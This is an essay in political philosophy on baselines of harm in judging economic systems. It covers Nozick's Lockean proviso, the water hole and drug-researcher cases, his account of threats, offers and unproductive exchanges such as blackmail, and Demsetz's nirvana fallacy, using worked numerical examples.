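# Nozick's baseline account of harm and the nirvana fallacy in evaluating economic systems

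## Why a charge of economic harm needs a baseline

Critics of an economic system often say that it harms people who live under it. Capitalism, socialism, private property and the rules of world trade have all faced this charge. The charge means at least that someone is worse off than in some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, notes that many accounts of harm make this kind of comparison but use different baselines.

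Robert Nozick and Harold Demsetz have shaped the argument over which baseline suits an economic system. Nozick (1938–2002), an American philosopher, compared private property with a world in which land and raw materials have no owners. This is a low baseline, since most people in a productive economy are much better off than they would be in such a world. Demsetz, an economist, criticized the opposite habit of condemning a real arrangement because an ideal one would be better, which economists now call the nirvana fallacy.

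### One worker and four wages

Suppose a worker earned 10 before a reform and earns 12 now. Under a different policy that the government could have introduced and sustained, the worker would earn 18. Under an ideal arrangement with no waste, corruption or ignorance, the worker would earn 30. Assume for simplicity that the wage alone determines how well the worker lives. Did the reform harm the worker?

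A *historical baseline* is how well off the person was before the event or system in question. Here it is 10, so, relative to it, the reform benefited the worker by 2.

A *counterfactual baseline* is how the person would have fared if the event had not happened or the system had been different. Things could have been different in many ways, so this definition does not yet give a number. If we compare the reform with the feasible policy, the baseline is 18 and the reform harmed the worker by 6. If we compare it with no reform, we need another figure. Perhaps wages were already rising and would have reached 12 without government help, in which case the reform neither harmed nor benefited the worker.

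A *moralised baseline* is how the person would fare if others acted, or institutions were arranged, as morality requires. Its value depends on one's moral view. Someone who thinks justice demands the best policy within reach will set it at 18, while someone who thinks justice demands only honest dealing and kept contracts might set it at 12. One can set it at 30 only by holding that morality requires the ideal.

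| Baseline | Wage in the baseline | Effect of the reform (actual wage 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: before the reform | 10 | benefit of 2 |
| Counterfactual: no reform, wages rising anyway | 12 | neither |
| Counterfactual: the feasible policy | 18 | harm of 6 |
| Moralised, if morality requires the ideal | 30 | harm of 18 |

The worker's pay is the same in every row. One response is only to compare the rows. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that an act is only better or worse for someone than a named alternative, and that there is no further fact about whether it harms them. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the more common view that we can simply say an act harms someone. People who accuse an economic system of harm usually want to make this kind of claim, because they offer the harm as a ground for blame, compensation or change. They therefore have to choose one row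 as the baseline and defend that choice.

### What speaks for and against each baseline

The historical baseline doesn't require anyone to guess what would have happened, but it can mislead when something else is changing at the same time. Immerman imagines a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline without stopping it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, yet the treatment helped. Similarly, if wages in a slump were heading from 10 to 5 and a relief programme held them at 8, someone comparing wages before and after would blame the programme for a loss of 2.

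Defenders of the historical baseline can solve some of these problems by asking what the event *caused*. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that harm always involves an actual worsening over time that some process has caused. By that test, the disease caused the harm, not the doctor. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, also finds the before-and-after comparison more plausible than the counterfactual one. Immerman thinks the causal test is not enough. If I push you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee, I have caused you to be worse off than you were a moment ago, but it seems odd to say that, all things considered, I harmed you.

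The counterfactual baseline works well for the patient and the push because it holds everything else fixed and varies only the event, much as a medical trial compares treated patients with untreated ones. It works poorly when what would otherwise have happened is just as bad or worse. Perry describes a fire that burns down a house just as a second fire would have reached it. The owner would have lost the house anyway, so on the counterfactual test the first fire did no harm, which Perry finds plainly wrong. Immerman discusses a furious man who chokes a philosopher, but who would have dismembered him if he hadn't learned some self-control in anger management. It would be strange to conclude that the choking did no harm.

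Governments can be in the furious man's position. Suppose the only other plan the worker's rulers would have considered was to cut the wage to 6. Compared with what would have happened, their reform leaves the worker 6 better off, even though they could easily have chosen the policy that pays 18. The worse their other plan, the better the reform looks by this measure. Arguments about economic harm often switch between what would have happened and what could have happened. A baseline of 18 compares the reform with an option that was available, whether or not anyone would have chosen it.

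A moralised baseline compares rulers' conduct with what they ought to have done, so bad rulers gain no advantage from their own bad intentions. But it can fail to count real harms. In Immerman's example, a parent can protect a toddler from an attacking dog only by hitting the dog with a rock. The parent does what morality requires, so on a moralised baseline the rock does not harm the dog, though it clearly does. Similarly, if justice required a government to stop protecting an inefficient industry, a moralised baseline would imply that the change did not harm the people who lost their jobs there. Circularity is another worry, because someone who has used a theory of justice to set the baseline cannot then offer the resulting harm as independent evidence that the system is unjust.

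People can easily switch baselines without noticing. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose analysis Perry examines, used a counterfactual test under which a person is harmed only if he is worse off than he would have been had the other party not acted as she did. Yet Feinberg also counted it as harm when a negligent doctor improves a patient's condition by less than she should have. He conceded in a footnote that this example works only if one compares the patient with how he would have been had the doctor acted *as she should*. That comparison uses a moralised baseline, and the worker whose wage rose from 10 to 12 when it might have risen to 18 looks much like the doctor's patient.

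### Taking away and not giving

Because the worker never had 18, one may doubt that the reform did any harm, even if one agrees that 18 was within reach. On this view, harming people means taking away something they have, and leaving them without a gain they could have had is only *failing to benefit* them. Perry, following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, argues against purely counterfactual tests of harm by noting that almost everyone would be better off if something had been different, which does not mean that something has harmed them all.

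Feinberg offered a case on the other side, in which a kidnapper detains a model on the day of a beauty pageant that she would have won, along with a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day before, but surely he has harmed her. Perry agrees, but argues that the harm lies in taking away her option to enter, and that the lost million is a consequence of that.

Treating an opportunity as something a person can hold saves the rule that harm requires a loss, but makes the rule much harder to apply, because many missed gains then count as losses. Suppose that before the reform the worker was free to move to a firm paying 18, and that the reform banned such moves while raising the wage in the old job to 12. The worker lost the opportunity to move, even though the pay went up. If instead no such job existed, and the legislature did not adopt a policy that would have created one, it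 is hard to name anything the worker held and lost. Perry is unsure how far the idea extends. The model loses the same option whether the organiser cancels the pageant for lack of money or someone shuts her out of it, but Perry doubts that the cancellation harms her in the same way.

The distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them gets so much attention because many people think it affects how strong our duties are. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, sets out a common position on which we have a strict obligation not to harm others but only a weak obligation, perhaps best left to private charity, to benefit people we have not harmed. On this view, whoever imposed the reform has a strong duty to make up the worker's gap between 12 and 18 if it is a harm, but only a weak one if it is a missed gain.

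Other positions give less weight to whether something counts as harm. Patten contrasts the strict view with one on which need by itself creates strong duties. In its purest form, this second view gives no ethical importance to the difference between harming and failing to help. Immerman takes an intermediate position, accepting that harming is worse than failing to help, other things being equal, but suggesting that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. For example, an adult who is supposed to be watching a niece at the beach and ignores her while she drowns has done something terrible. A finding that an economic system harms nobody therefore clears the system of blame only on the further assumption that failures to help matter little.

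### Where Nozick stands

Nozick accepted something close to the strict view. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins from individual rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that these rights are negative, meaning that they forbid doing certain things to people but do not require anyone to do things for them. Nozick concluded that a legitimate state may do no more than protect life, liberty, property and contract.

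Nozick's account of who may own what is the *entitlement theory*, under which a person is entitled to a holding if it has the right kind of history. A principle of acquisition governs how an unowned thing can become someone's property, and a principle of transfer governs how property can pass from one person to another, for instance by exchange or gift. A principle of rectification deals with holdings that came about by breaking the other two. If everyone is entitled to what they hold, the distribution is just, however unequal. Nozick called each principle a "complicated truth" and did not try to state it in full. To apply the theory to the worker, we look at how the employer came by the firm and how the two of them came to agree on 12. It is not an injustice in itself that another policy would have produced 18.

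Nozick's theory needs a baseline at the point of acquisition, because when someone takes an unowned thing as private property, everyone else loses the liberty to use it. He therefore added a condition adapted from John Locke, the Lockean proviso, that the taking must not worsen the situation of others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked what "worsen" should be measured against: "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" He wrote that fixing the baseline needed a more detailed investigation than he could give. In practice, his baseline was a situation in which people go on using things that nobody owns. He thought a society with private property was so much more productive that only a catastrophe, or something like life on a desert island, would bring anyone below that baseline.

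Nozick's theory is historical because it traces how people came by their holdings, but the baseline in his proviso is counterfactual. It is how others would fare if they could still use the thing freely, which may differ from how they lived at any earlier date. Nozick also asked whether a whole system of permanent property, and not just a single act of taking, worsens the situation of people who arrive too late to appropriate anything, so the proviso is relevant to judging economies. This test compares the worker's 12 with whatever the worker would have if resources had stayed unowned, and it does not use the figures 18 and 30.

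Nozick wrote no general theory of harm. "Nozick's baseline account", as this series of cases uses the term, is a reconstruction from his tests for whether someone is made worse off in two works, the 1974 book and an earlier essay, "Coercion" (1969). The essay distinguishes threats, which are proposals to make someone worse off, from offers, which are proposals to make someone better off. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Nozick used two baselines in the essay, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. Morality can therefore help to set the baseline in the essay, while in the book the baseline is a world without owners. Nozick did not combine the two accounts, and it is an open question whether they fit together. After 1974 he neither developed the book's doctrine further nor replied to its many critics.

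### The nirvana fallacy as a mistake about baselines

The *nirvana fallacy* is the mistake of condemning a real arrangement because it falls short of an ideal that no available arrangement would reach. Demsetz called it the "nirvana approach" in 1969 and, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another instead.

Demsetz was writing about efficiency, but his complaint also applies to harm because it concerns the choice of comparison. A critic who condemns the reform because the worker earns 12 rather than 30 is comparing 12 with the wrong figure. Of the shortfall of 18, an available policy could have removed only 6.

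Demsetz's objection allows the comparison with 18, but Nozick's proviso rules it out because, on his account, the worker has no claim to gains from a system nobody was obliged to set up. A defender of the reform therefore cannot answer a complaint about the missing 6 just by citing the nirvana fallacy. The defender needs either evidence that 18 was unattainable or an argument like Nozick's about what people may claim from one another.

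Lack of data is only one reason it can be hard to settle whether 18 was feasible. Heath (2025), in *Hussain on the Market*, holds that a critique of capitalism must identify a problem that not all other feasible systems share; otherwise, it is only a complaint about the human condition. But Heath argues that what counts as feasible is usually a normative question, though it sounds technical. Suppose that the policy paying 18 depends on a tax that the owners of firms would evade. One economist might treat the evasion as a fixed constraint and rule the policy out. Another might treat it as misconduct that the owners could stop, and keep 18 as the baseline. They could then disagree about whether the reform harmed the worker, even if they agreed on every forecast.

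## The only water hole in the desert: Nozick's test for taking property

People get most of what they own through sale, gift or inheritance, but all of it can be traced back to land or raw material that nobody owned. In *Nozick on Appropriation*, the Marxist philosopher Cohen stresses that buying and selling only transfer titles, so market outcomes are no more legitimate than the titles people started with. A defence of private property like Nozick's therefore needs an account of *original appropriation*, the act by which an unowned thing first becomes someone's private property.

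Locke held that people come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it. Nozick questioned this. If an astronaut clears a patch of Mars, it is unclear whether he has mixed his labour with the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I seem to lose the juice rather than gain the sea. Labour may make things more valuable, but that would explain at most why the labourer owns the added value. Nozick offered no theory to replace Locke's. As Ralf Bader observes in a passage that the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes, he only revised the condition Locke had attached to acquiring property.

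Locke's condition for taking property was that there be "enough and as good left in common for others". Nozick thought its purpose was to keep other people's situation from being worsened, and he based his own proviso on that. If I take a grain of sand from Coney Island, nobody else may use that grain, but nobody is worse off, because there is plenty of sand left. Nozick added that if I did something useful enough with my grain, the benefit to others could make up for the liberty they had lost. Such benefits matter a great deal to his defence of modern property, because land and water are less plentiful than sand.

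### From Z back to A

Many people think Locke's proviso once held but no longer does, because the good land is gone. Nozick saw that this view could undermine private property altogether. Suppose that settlers, A to Z, arrive in a valley one at a time, each hoping to fence off a plot for good. Y fences the last plot worth having, which leaves nothing for Z. This worsens Z's situation, so the proviso forbids it. But if Y had no right to take that plot, then X was the last person who could rightfully take one. X's taking left Y with no plot Y could rightfully take, which worsened Y's situation, so the proviso forbids that too. The same reasoning disqualifies W, then V, and so on back to A, who fenced a single plot in an empty valley. If the argument works, nobody can ever have acquired permanent property in anything that eventually ran out.

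Nozick replied that the argument conflates two losses. Z may lose the chance to appropriate, which is the chance to improve his position by becoming an owner. Z may also lose the liberty to use, which is the freedom to walk on, drink from or gather from what used to be open to everyone. A strict proviso would protect against both losses, unless something else made up for the lost chance. A weak proviso protects only the liberty to use. Suppose the settlers have left unfenced a river meadow that is too small to divide into plots but big enough for everyone to graze a few animals. Z cannot own any of it, but he can use it as he could before Y fenced the last plot. Under the weak proviso Y has done nothing wrong, so the argument cannot move back from Y to X.

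People who rely on the meadow can still lose out. As owners fence off more land, more of these people crowd onto what is left. Nozick accepted that appropriation would have to stop well before crowding made them worse off.

The economist Murray Rothbard objected that Nozick's proviso could outlaw all private property in land, because every taking leaves less for others to take. Schwember and Loewe (2021), in *No empeorar la situación de otros*, answer that this objection applies to the strict version, which Nozick rejected. In their view, his theory allows private owners to hold all the land in the world, but not to stop others from using land in ways that were open to them before, unless there is an equally good alternative.

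Nozick adopted the weak proviso hesitantly. He thought it arguable that nobody can complain if takers respect it, but admitted that this is less clear than with the strict version. One reason for doubt is that Feinberg's kidnapped model loses only an opportunity, yet surely suffers harm. The chance to become a landowner also seems to be worth something, and Nozick did not explain why losing it should count for nothing. The main reason to ignore the loss is that counting it would restart the regress, unless owners gave something back.

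### Which losses count

Nozick's own proviso is roughly that an act that would normally give someone a permanent, inheritable property right does not do so if it worsens the position of people who are no longer free to use the thing. The loss has to result from their no longer being free to use it. Suppose I gather unowned clay and start selling pots in competition with the village potter. The potter earns less because he has lost customers, but there is still clay for him to dig. Nozick excluded such losses from competition. Because he chose the weak proviso, he also excluded the loss people suffer when there are fewer things left to appropriate.

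Someone whose taking would fail the test can pass it by compensating the people who lose from it. If I fence off the village spring but pipe as much water to every house as people used to carry home, nobody is below the baseline and the spring can be mine. The French socialist Charles Fourier had argued that civilisation took away people's liberty to hunt, gather and pasture animals, so society owes them a guaranteed minimum. Nozick thought this went too far, and that society owes this compensation only to people, if any, who have lost more from civilisation than they have gained.

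### Water, islands and drugs

Nozick took the water hole case from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall. Several people are crossing a desert, and one of them, a few miles ahead of the rest, reaches the only water and appropriates all of it. If he had left it unowned, the others would have drunk freely when they arrived. Now they can drink only on his terms, with no other water to make up for the loss. Nozick concluded that he may not take the only water hole and charge what he likes.

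The proviso also limits purchases. If one person may not appropriate all the drinking water, he may not appropriate some and buy the rest. Nozick thought this would almost never happen, because each purchase would raise the price of the remaining water. But he imagined a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once, each of whom sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. The first takings may all have been permissible, but together with the later sales they breach the proviso. Nozick wrote that every owner's title includes the proviso's "historical shadow".

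Nozick's test can also limit the rights of an owner who has done nothing new. Suppose several people each own a water hole, and a drought dries up every hole but one. The remaining owner did not cause the drought, and his claim was unobjectionable while there was other water. Even so, he may no longer charge what he likes, because people could drink there if he did not own it. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off as a trespasser. Nozick thought the owners' rights never extended that far, rather than that the emergency overrode them. An overridden right leaves a moral trace, perhaps a claim to damages, and he found none in these cases.

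Nozick also considered a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. He held that the researcher does not worsen the situation of people who cannot meet those terms, even though they may die, as travellers without water may. The chemicals are still easy to get, so others are as free to make the drug as they were before he started. Nozick likened him to the only surgeon able to perform an operation, who eats ordinary food to keep up his strength. By eating, the surgeon takes nothing from his patients that they cannot easily replace. Someone who buys the researcher's whole stock does not breach the proviso either.

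We can see why the cases differ by imagining each without the owner. If nobody had claimed the water hole, the water would still be there and the travellers would drink it. If the researcher had never gone into the laboratory, there would be no drug, and the patients would be just as ill as they are now. The owner of the water hole is charging people for something they could have had without him. In both cases the need may be equally desperate and one person may control the whole supply, but neither fact decides the matter for Nozick.

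A small change to the drought case reverses the verdict. Nozick remarked in a footnote that the case would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. Presumably this is because the hole would otherwise have dried up like the rest, which makes its water more like the drug. Schwember and Loewe give two more examples. In the first, my neighbour's house is on fire and he needs to escape over a bridge that I built across the ravine between us. Nozick's proviso does not oblige me to let him cross, since without me there would be no bridge. In the second, a castaway wants to land on a private island only to sunbathe. The proviso protects him, since he could have used the beach if nobody owned it.

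Many readers will think these verdicts are the wrong way round. A rule based on need would let the neighbour cross and might require the researcher to sell. Nozick rejected such a rule, arguing that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, since other people may already have rights over those things. This reply depends on the choice of baseline. Once the drug exists, the researcher could easily sell it at a price patients could afford, and they are worse off than if he did. Someone who uses that option as the baseline will say that he harms them. Nozick's baseline leaves it out, so on his account the researcher only fails to benefit them.

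A harder case is someone who finds a substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes the entire supply. At first he worsens nobody's situation, since no one else would have found it. But the longer he holds it, the more likely it is that somebody else would have found it by now. The baseline therefore rises over time, so Nozick suggested that the finder's right might have to shrink, for instance through a limit on leaving the substance to heirs.

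He treated patents similarly. A patent does not deprive people of an invention that would not exist without the inventor, but it does deprive anyone who later invents the same thing independently. Nozick so thought that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their inventions, though they might have to prove that they had worked independently. Such cases would be rare and hard to judge, because people who know of an invention seldom try to invent it again. He proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a patent last about as long as independent discovery would have taken. Economists tend instead to judge the length of patents by asking how best to pay for invention.

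### How low the baseline is

We can easily say what the travellers in the desert would otherwise have had, but this is much harder to say for someone born today in a country where all the useful land already has an owner. This person has lost the liberty to use land as well as the chance to appropriate it, and has no river meadow to fall back on. Nozick answered that private property gives latecomers other things in return. It tends to put resources in the hands of people who use them productively. Someone with a new idea can try it without first persuading a central committee. People can choose which risks to bear, some owners save resources to sell later, and a worker whom one employer dislikes can look for another. Nozick used these points only to rebut the charge that private property leaves latecomers worse off, not to show that it maximises welfare, as a utilitarian might.

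Nozick admitted that he had not settled which baseline to use when judging whether taking property leaves others worse off. To find out how much the choice matters, he suggested estimating what share of income comes from land and raw materials in their natural state rather than from human effort, and what share of present wealth derives from such income in the past. If these shares are small, theories with different baselines will not differ much in practice. Nozick had no precise figures. He cited David Friedman, a libertarian economist, who suggested an upper limit of 5 percent of US national income for the first share but did not estimate the second.

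But income shares may be a poor guide to what people lose. Water can cost very little in a normal year even though people die without it, so its price is weak evidence of how much cutting them off would harm them.

A few pages later, Nozick wrote as if he knew roughly where the baseline lay, calling it "so low" that only a catastrophe would bring anyone below it. He believed that a free market would not in fact breach the proviso, and that people would take little interest in the possibility if governments had not acted wrongfully in the past. He called this last point an empirical historical claim but gave no evidence for it. His confidence makes sense if the alternative to private property is a world without owners. It would need a different defence if the alternative were some other system of ownership, and Cohen's objection starts from that possibility.

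### One holding or the whole system

Nozick's wording can be read as either of two tests. On the *holding-by-holding reading*, we compare how others fare now with how they would fare if one particular piece of property had stayed open to everyone. On the *system-wide reading*, a holding breaches the proviso only if it leaves someone worse off than they would be in a world without private property.

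Vallentyne (2006), in *Robert Nozick, Anarchy, State and Utopia*, adopts the holding-by-holding reading. He holds that an appropriation must leave no one with less overall wellbeing than they would have if the object remained in common use. Nozick's statement of the proviso supports him, since it concerns people who are no longer at liberty to use "the thing". *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso* defends the system-wide reading. It points out that Nozick asked whether "a system allowing appropriation and permanent property" worsens the situation of latecomers, and immediately listed the benefits of private property in general. Vallentyne has elsewhere called the reference to a system a slip, but that does not easily explain why Nozick listed those benefits.

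The readings differ over which benefits can make up for a lost liberty. Suppose we score how well people live. A traveller from a rich town scores 100, and would score 20 in a world that had never had private property. He reaches the last water hole in the drought, and the owner asks a price that would bring him down to 40. If that one hole had stayed unowned, he would have drunk for free and remained at 100, so on the holding-by-holding reading the owner makes him worse off by 60. On the system-wide reading he is still 20 above the baseline, so the owner would breach the proviso only by asking a price that brought him below 20 or by turning him away to die. Nozick wrote that the owner may not charge whatever he likes, but did not say what the limit is.

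On the system-wide reading, even turning the traveller away is a breach only if we compare his prospects from that moment on. If we compare whole lives, living comfortably for forty years and then dying of thirst might still be better than a long life at 20. A defender of this reading who wants to keep Nozick's verdict on the water hole therefore cannot compare whole lives.

Vallentyne thinks that the holding-by-holding reading also sets a low baseline, because people have too little incentive to preserve what everyone may use. If an owner looks after a pasture that the village would otherwise have ruined, and sells its milk cheaply, the villagers may well end up better off. Other philosophers think this test is very hard to pass. *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso* quotes David Schmidtz as saying that virtually no one believes a particular first taking has much chance of passing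 it in a world of scarcity. Someone who acquires every emerald and refuses to sell gives little in return to people who want one. If most holdings fail the test, the proviso rules out much of the property that Nozick set out to defend, which is a good reason to doubt that he intended this reading.

Nozick's examples also favour the system-wide reading. They concern water and refuge, which people may die without, and he never complains about an owner who has all the emeralds or the most beautiful beaches. Joachim Wündisch, who argues in *Nozick's Proviso* (2013) that interpreters have misunderstood this part of the theory, gives a less persuasive example. Two firms sell timber, and a customer tired of their prices claims a forest for herself. The price of timber falls and both firms lose money, yet it would be strange to say she owes them compensation. But Nozick had already excluded losses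 from competition, so someone who favours the holding-by-holding reading can agree that she owes them nothing.

The system-wide reading is the more lenient of the two, but a rise in average income cannot satisfy it if some people fall below the baseline. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* considers the inhabitants of Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific island state that may be flooded by rising seas because of industry elsewhere. If nobody rescues them, they will have fared worse than they would have in a world without private property, and every car and factory that contributed to the flooding will be an unjust holding. Because the islanders already share in the benefits of private property, passage to a country such as Australia and a small payment might be enough to compensate them, and it would not matter who paid. Wild animals, if they have rights, could be owed much more, because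 they have gained almost nothing from private property to offset their losses.

Poverty within rich countries may raise the same problem. Blincoe argues that even though Nozick's proviso is permissive, he must either accept taxes that guarantee a compensatory level of welfare, which goes far beyond his minimal state, or admit that his theory fails its own test.

It is also hard to say what life at the system-wide baseline would be like. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* describes it as a world that has progressed, but extremely slowly. People alive today would not exist there, because such a different history would have produced different people. The paper suggests that we could instead compare each actual person with someone sufficiently similar in that world, though this makes the comparison even more speculative.

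Nozick applied the proviso to later transfers as well as to first takings. Schwember and Loewe argue that the two call for different baselines, and that the baseline does not always lie in some early stage of history. If they are right, someone who bought up a modern city's entire water supply could not defend the price by showing that the residents still lived better than hunter-gatherers.

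## The beaten slave and the blackmailer: Nozick on threats and unproductive exchange

Nozick used baselines other than a world without owners when he wrote about what one person may demand of another, in "Coercion" (1969) and in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. These baselines matter for evaluating economic systems because people who defend markets often say that both sides gain from a bargain, and whether they do depends on how each would have fared otherwise.

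### Threats and offers

On Nozick's account, roughly, I coerce you out of doing something if I threaten to make doing it worse for you and you give it up partly for that reason. Offers also change what people do, so he needed a way to tell the two apart. The wording isn't enough, because "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out. Nozick classed a proposal as a threat if it makes the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and as an offer if it makes them better.

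To apply the test, we compare the outcome of the proposal that the recipient would like less with the expected course of events. A robber will hurt his victim if she keeps her purse. Normally she would keep it and stay unhurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent will not provide a holiday if the customer does not pay. People do not normally get free holidays, so the travel agent is making an offer.

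"Expected" can mean either what we predict or what we think people ought to do, and Nozick used the example of a slave to show that the same proposal can be an offer under one meaning and a threat under the other. An owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets the beating he would have had anyway. But morality requires the owner not to beat him at all, and compared with that, refusing leaves the slave worse off, so the proposal is a threat.

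The first comparison uses a counterfactual baseline and the second a moralised one. If we used only the first, an owner who said he would beat his slave unless the slave obeyed would be making a threat if he had never beaten him before. If he beat him daily, he would be making an offer, so his past cruelty would count in his favour.

Nozick's rule for such cases was to use whichever of the two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. The rule does not always select the morally required course. Nozick also described a drug dealer who usually sells to a user for cash, but one day says that he will hand over the drugs only if the user beats somebody up. The dealer is not morally required to supply drugs, so by the moral standard he is making an offer. But the user prefers the usual sale, so by Nozick's rule the dealer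 is making a threat.

Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should count when the two baselines diverge but not when they coincide, and concluded that it should always count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can want almost anything. Customers would like free electricity and workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who proposes to fire a shirker would be coercing him. Nozick's rule avoids this because it lets the recipient choose only between the two baselines, and neither includes pay for nothing.

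Harry Frankfurt raised a different problem. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they would normally be, but seems to be making a poorer offer rather than a threat. Nozick's rule does not help, since the customers would prefer the old price. The drug dealer has also changed his terms for the worse, so someone who agrees with Frankfurt about the merchant may doubt Nozick's verdict on the dealer.

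In Nozick's example of the drowning swimmer, whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what we think morality requires. The swimmer is far from shore, and the only person near enough to help is a man in a boat, who will rescue him only if he promises to pay a large sum. The proposal is a very good offer if we expect the swimmer to drown without the man's help, but a threat to leave him to die if we expect people in boats to rescue the drowning. The swimmer would prefer a free rescue, so Nozick's rule makes the proposal a threat as long as morality requires the man to help.

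This is awkward for Nozick's later view that rights are only negative. One can hold that the man ought to help even though the swimmer has no right to his help. In that case, the proposal is a threat if the baseline includes everything morality requires, but an offer if it includes only what people have a right to. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard work on the subject, *Coercion* (1987), thought the baseline was often best understood in terms of rights.

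### Paying someone to do nothing

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers what people owe to someone whose risky activity they forbid. He thinks that if they stop an epileptic from driving, they should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis, because driving is a normal part of almost everyone's life. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an especially dangerous process but has other profitable ones. The manufacturer is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but the baseline here is what people can ordinarily do, so he is not disadvantaged "as compared to the normal situation".

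The epileptic might ask for the larger amount he could have got by bargaining over his agreement not to drive. Nozick rejected this on the ground that some exchanges are not *productive*. Buying bread leaves me better off than if the baker had nothing to do with me, but paying a racketeer not to smash my shop window gets me only what I would have had if he had never come near me.

This comparison alone is not enough to identify an unproductive exchange. Suppose my neighbour wants to put up a hideous building on his own land, which he has a right to do, and I pay him not to. I would have been better off if he had never existed, since nobody else would have wanted such a building. Nozick still counted the exchange as productive. But if the neighbour has no wish to build and draws up the plans only so that I will pay him to drop them, the exchange is unproductive. It would still be unproductive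 if he tried to sell several households his promise not to build.

To distinguish the two neighbours, Nozick asked what would happen if everyone knew that such payments were impossible. The first neighbour would still build, and I would have to look at the result. The second would never have made the plans, so I would lose nothing. An exchange is unproductive when the buyer is no better off than if the seller were absent, and would also lose nothing if the exchange were impossible.

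Blackmail meets both conditions. The victim would be just as well off if the blackmailer did not exist, and no worse off if nobody could sell silence, because the blackmailer would then have no reason to threaten to talk. Nozick concluded that a seller of silence may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet, which does not include the money he hoped to get from the victim. His example is an author who finds a secret while researching a book. Suppose the book would earn 50,000 with the secret and 45,000 without it. The author may charge 5,000 to leave the secret out, even if the person it concerns would pay 100,000.

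Yet the author closely resembles the neighbour who really wants to build. If nobody could sell silence, he would publish, and the person would be worse off. Nozick let the parties to a productive exchange divide the gains as they liked, so it is not clear why he limited the author to 5,000. Nozick also noticed that without the blackmailer, someone else might have found the secret and asked for more, in which case the victim is better off with this blackmailer. He did not think it worth the effort to restate the test to exclude such complications.

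Whether the law may forbid blackmail is a further question. Rothbard thought blackmail would be legal in a free society because the blackmailer uses no violence and takes money for the service of not publicising something. Nozick rejected this, and Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, reads him as holding that unproductiveness is a sufficient reason for a ban. But Nozick's state exists to protect rights, and telling a true secret does not usually violate anyone's rights.

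The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* trace the difficulty to his wording. His principle of compensation covers forbidding acts that "might harm" others, rather than acts that might violate their rights, which lets him say that people may suppress blackmail if they duly compensate the blackmailer. But in an endnote to the following chapter, Nozick wrote that "harm" throughout the book refers only to "border crossings", by which he means crossing the boundary set by a person's rights. If he kept to that definition, revealing a secret to which nobody has a right would not be a harm, and the principle would give no ground for banning blackmail.

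### Whether one idea unites the tests

The table compares three of these cases with the water hole from Nozick's discussion of property, and shows how the person would fare on each baseline.

| Person | If things go as usual | If the other party does what morality requires | If the other party has nothing to do with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | beaten | not beaten | not beaten |
| Drowning swimmer | drowns | rescued free, if there is a duty to rescue | drowns |
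| Blackmail victim | secret stays hidden | depends on whether telling it is wrong | secret stays hidden |
| Traveller at the only water hole | depends on what the owner usually charges | depends on whether the water is really his | drinks free |

The last column comes closest to a single idea, which is that the slave owner, the blackmailer and the owner of the water hole all want something in return for lifting a burden that would not exist without them. The drug researcher imposes no such burden. Frankfurt proposed a similar "subtraction baseline" for threats, whose name suggests that we leave out what the proposer contributes. On that reading, the merchant with higher prices is only making a poorer offer, because without him there would be nothing to buy.

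But this idea does not fit everything Nozick said. Without the man in the boat, the swimmer drowns, so the man's demand for payment is an offer even if he has a duty to help. The neighbour who wants to build is a burden too, yet Nozick let him charge for not building. And on the system-wide reading of the proviso, we have to imagine away private property as a whole, a much larger change than removing one owner.

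We also need to decide how much of the other party's conduct to exclude from the baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, gives the best-known defence of the view that offers can coerce. In one of his cases, an employer offers work to someone destitute on an island, at a wage that barely keeps her alive. If we remove only the offer, she is still destitute, so the offer improves her situation. But suppose she is destitute only because the employer prevents anyone from building a boat. If we remove that interference too, she could leave for the mainland and do better there. Zimmerman uses this second baseline and concludes that the offer is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion may lie in stopping the boats rather than in the offer, which would make the dispute largely verbal. On either view, we have to consider what the employer did before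 making the offer.

### Does coercion presuppose a theory of rights?

Wertheimer's is the most prominent account that uses a moralised baseline. On his view, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The main objection to such accounts is that we cannot tell who is coercing whom until we know what rights people have.

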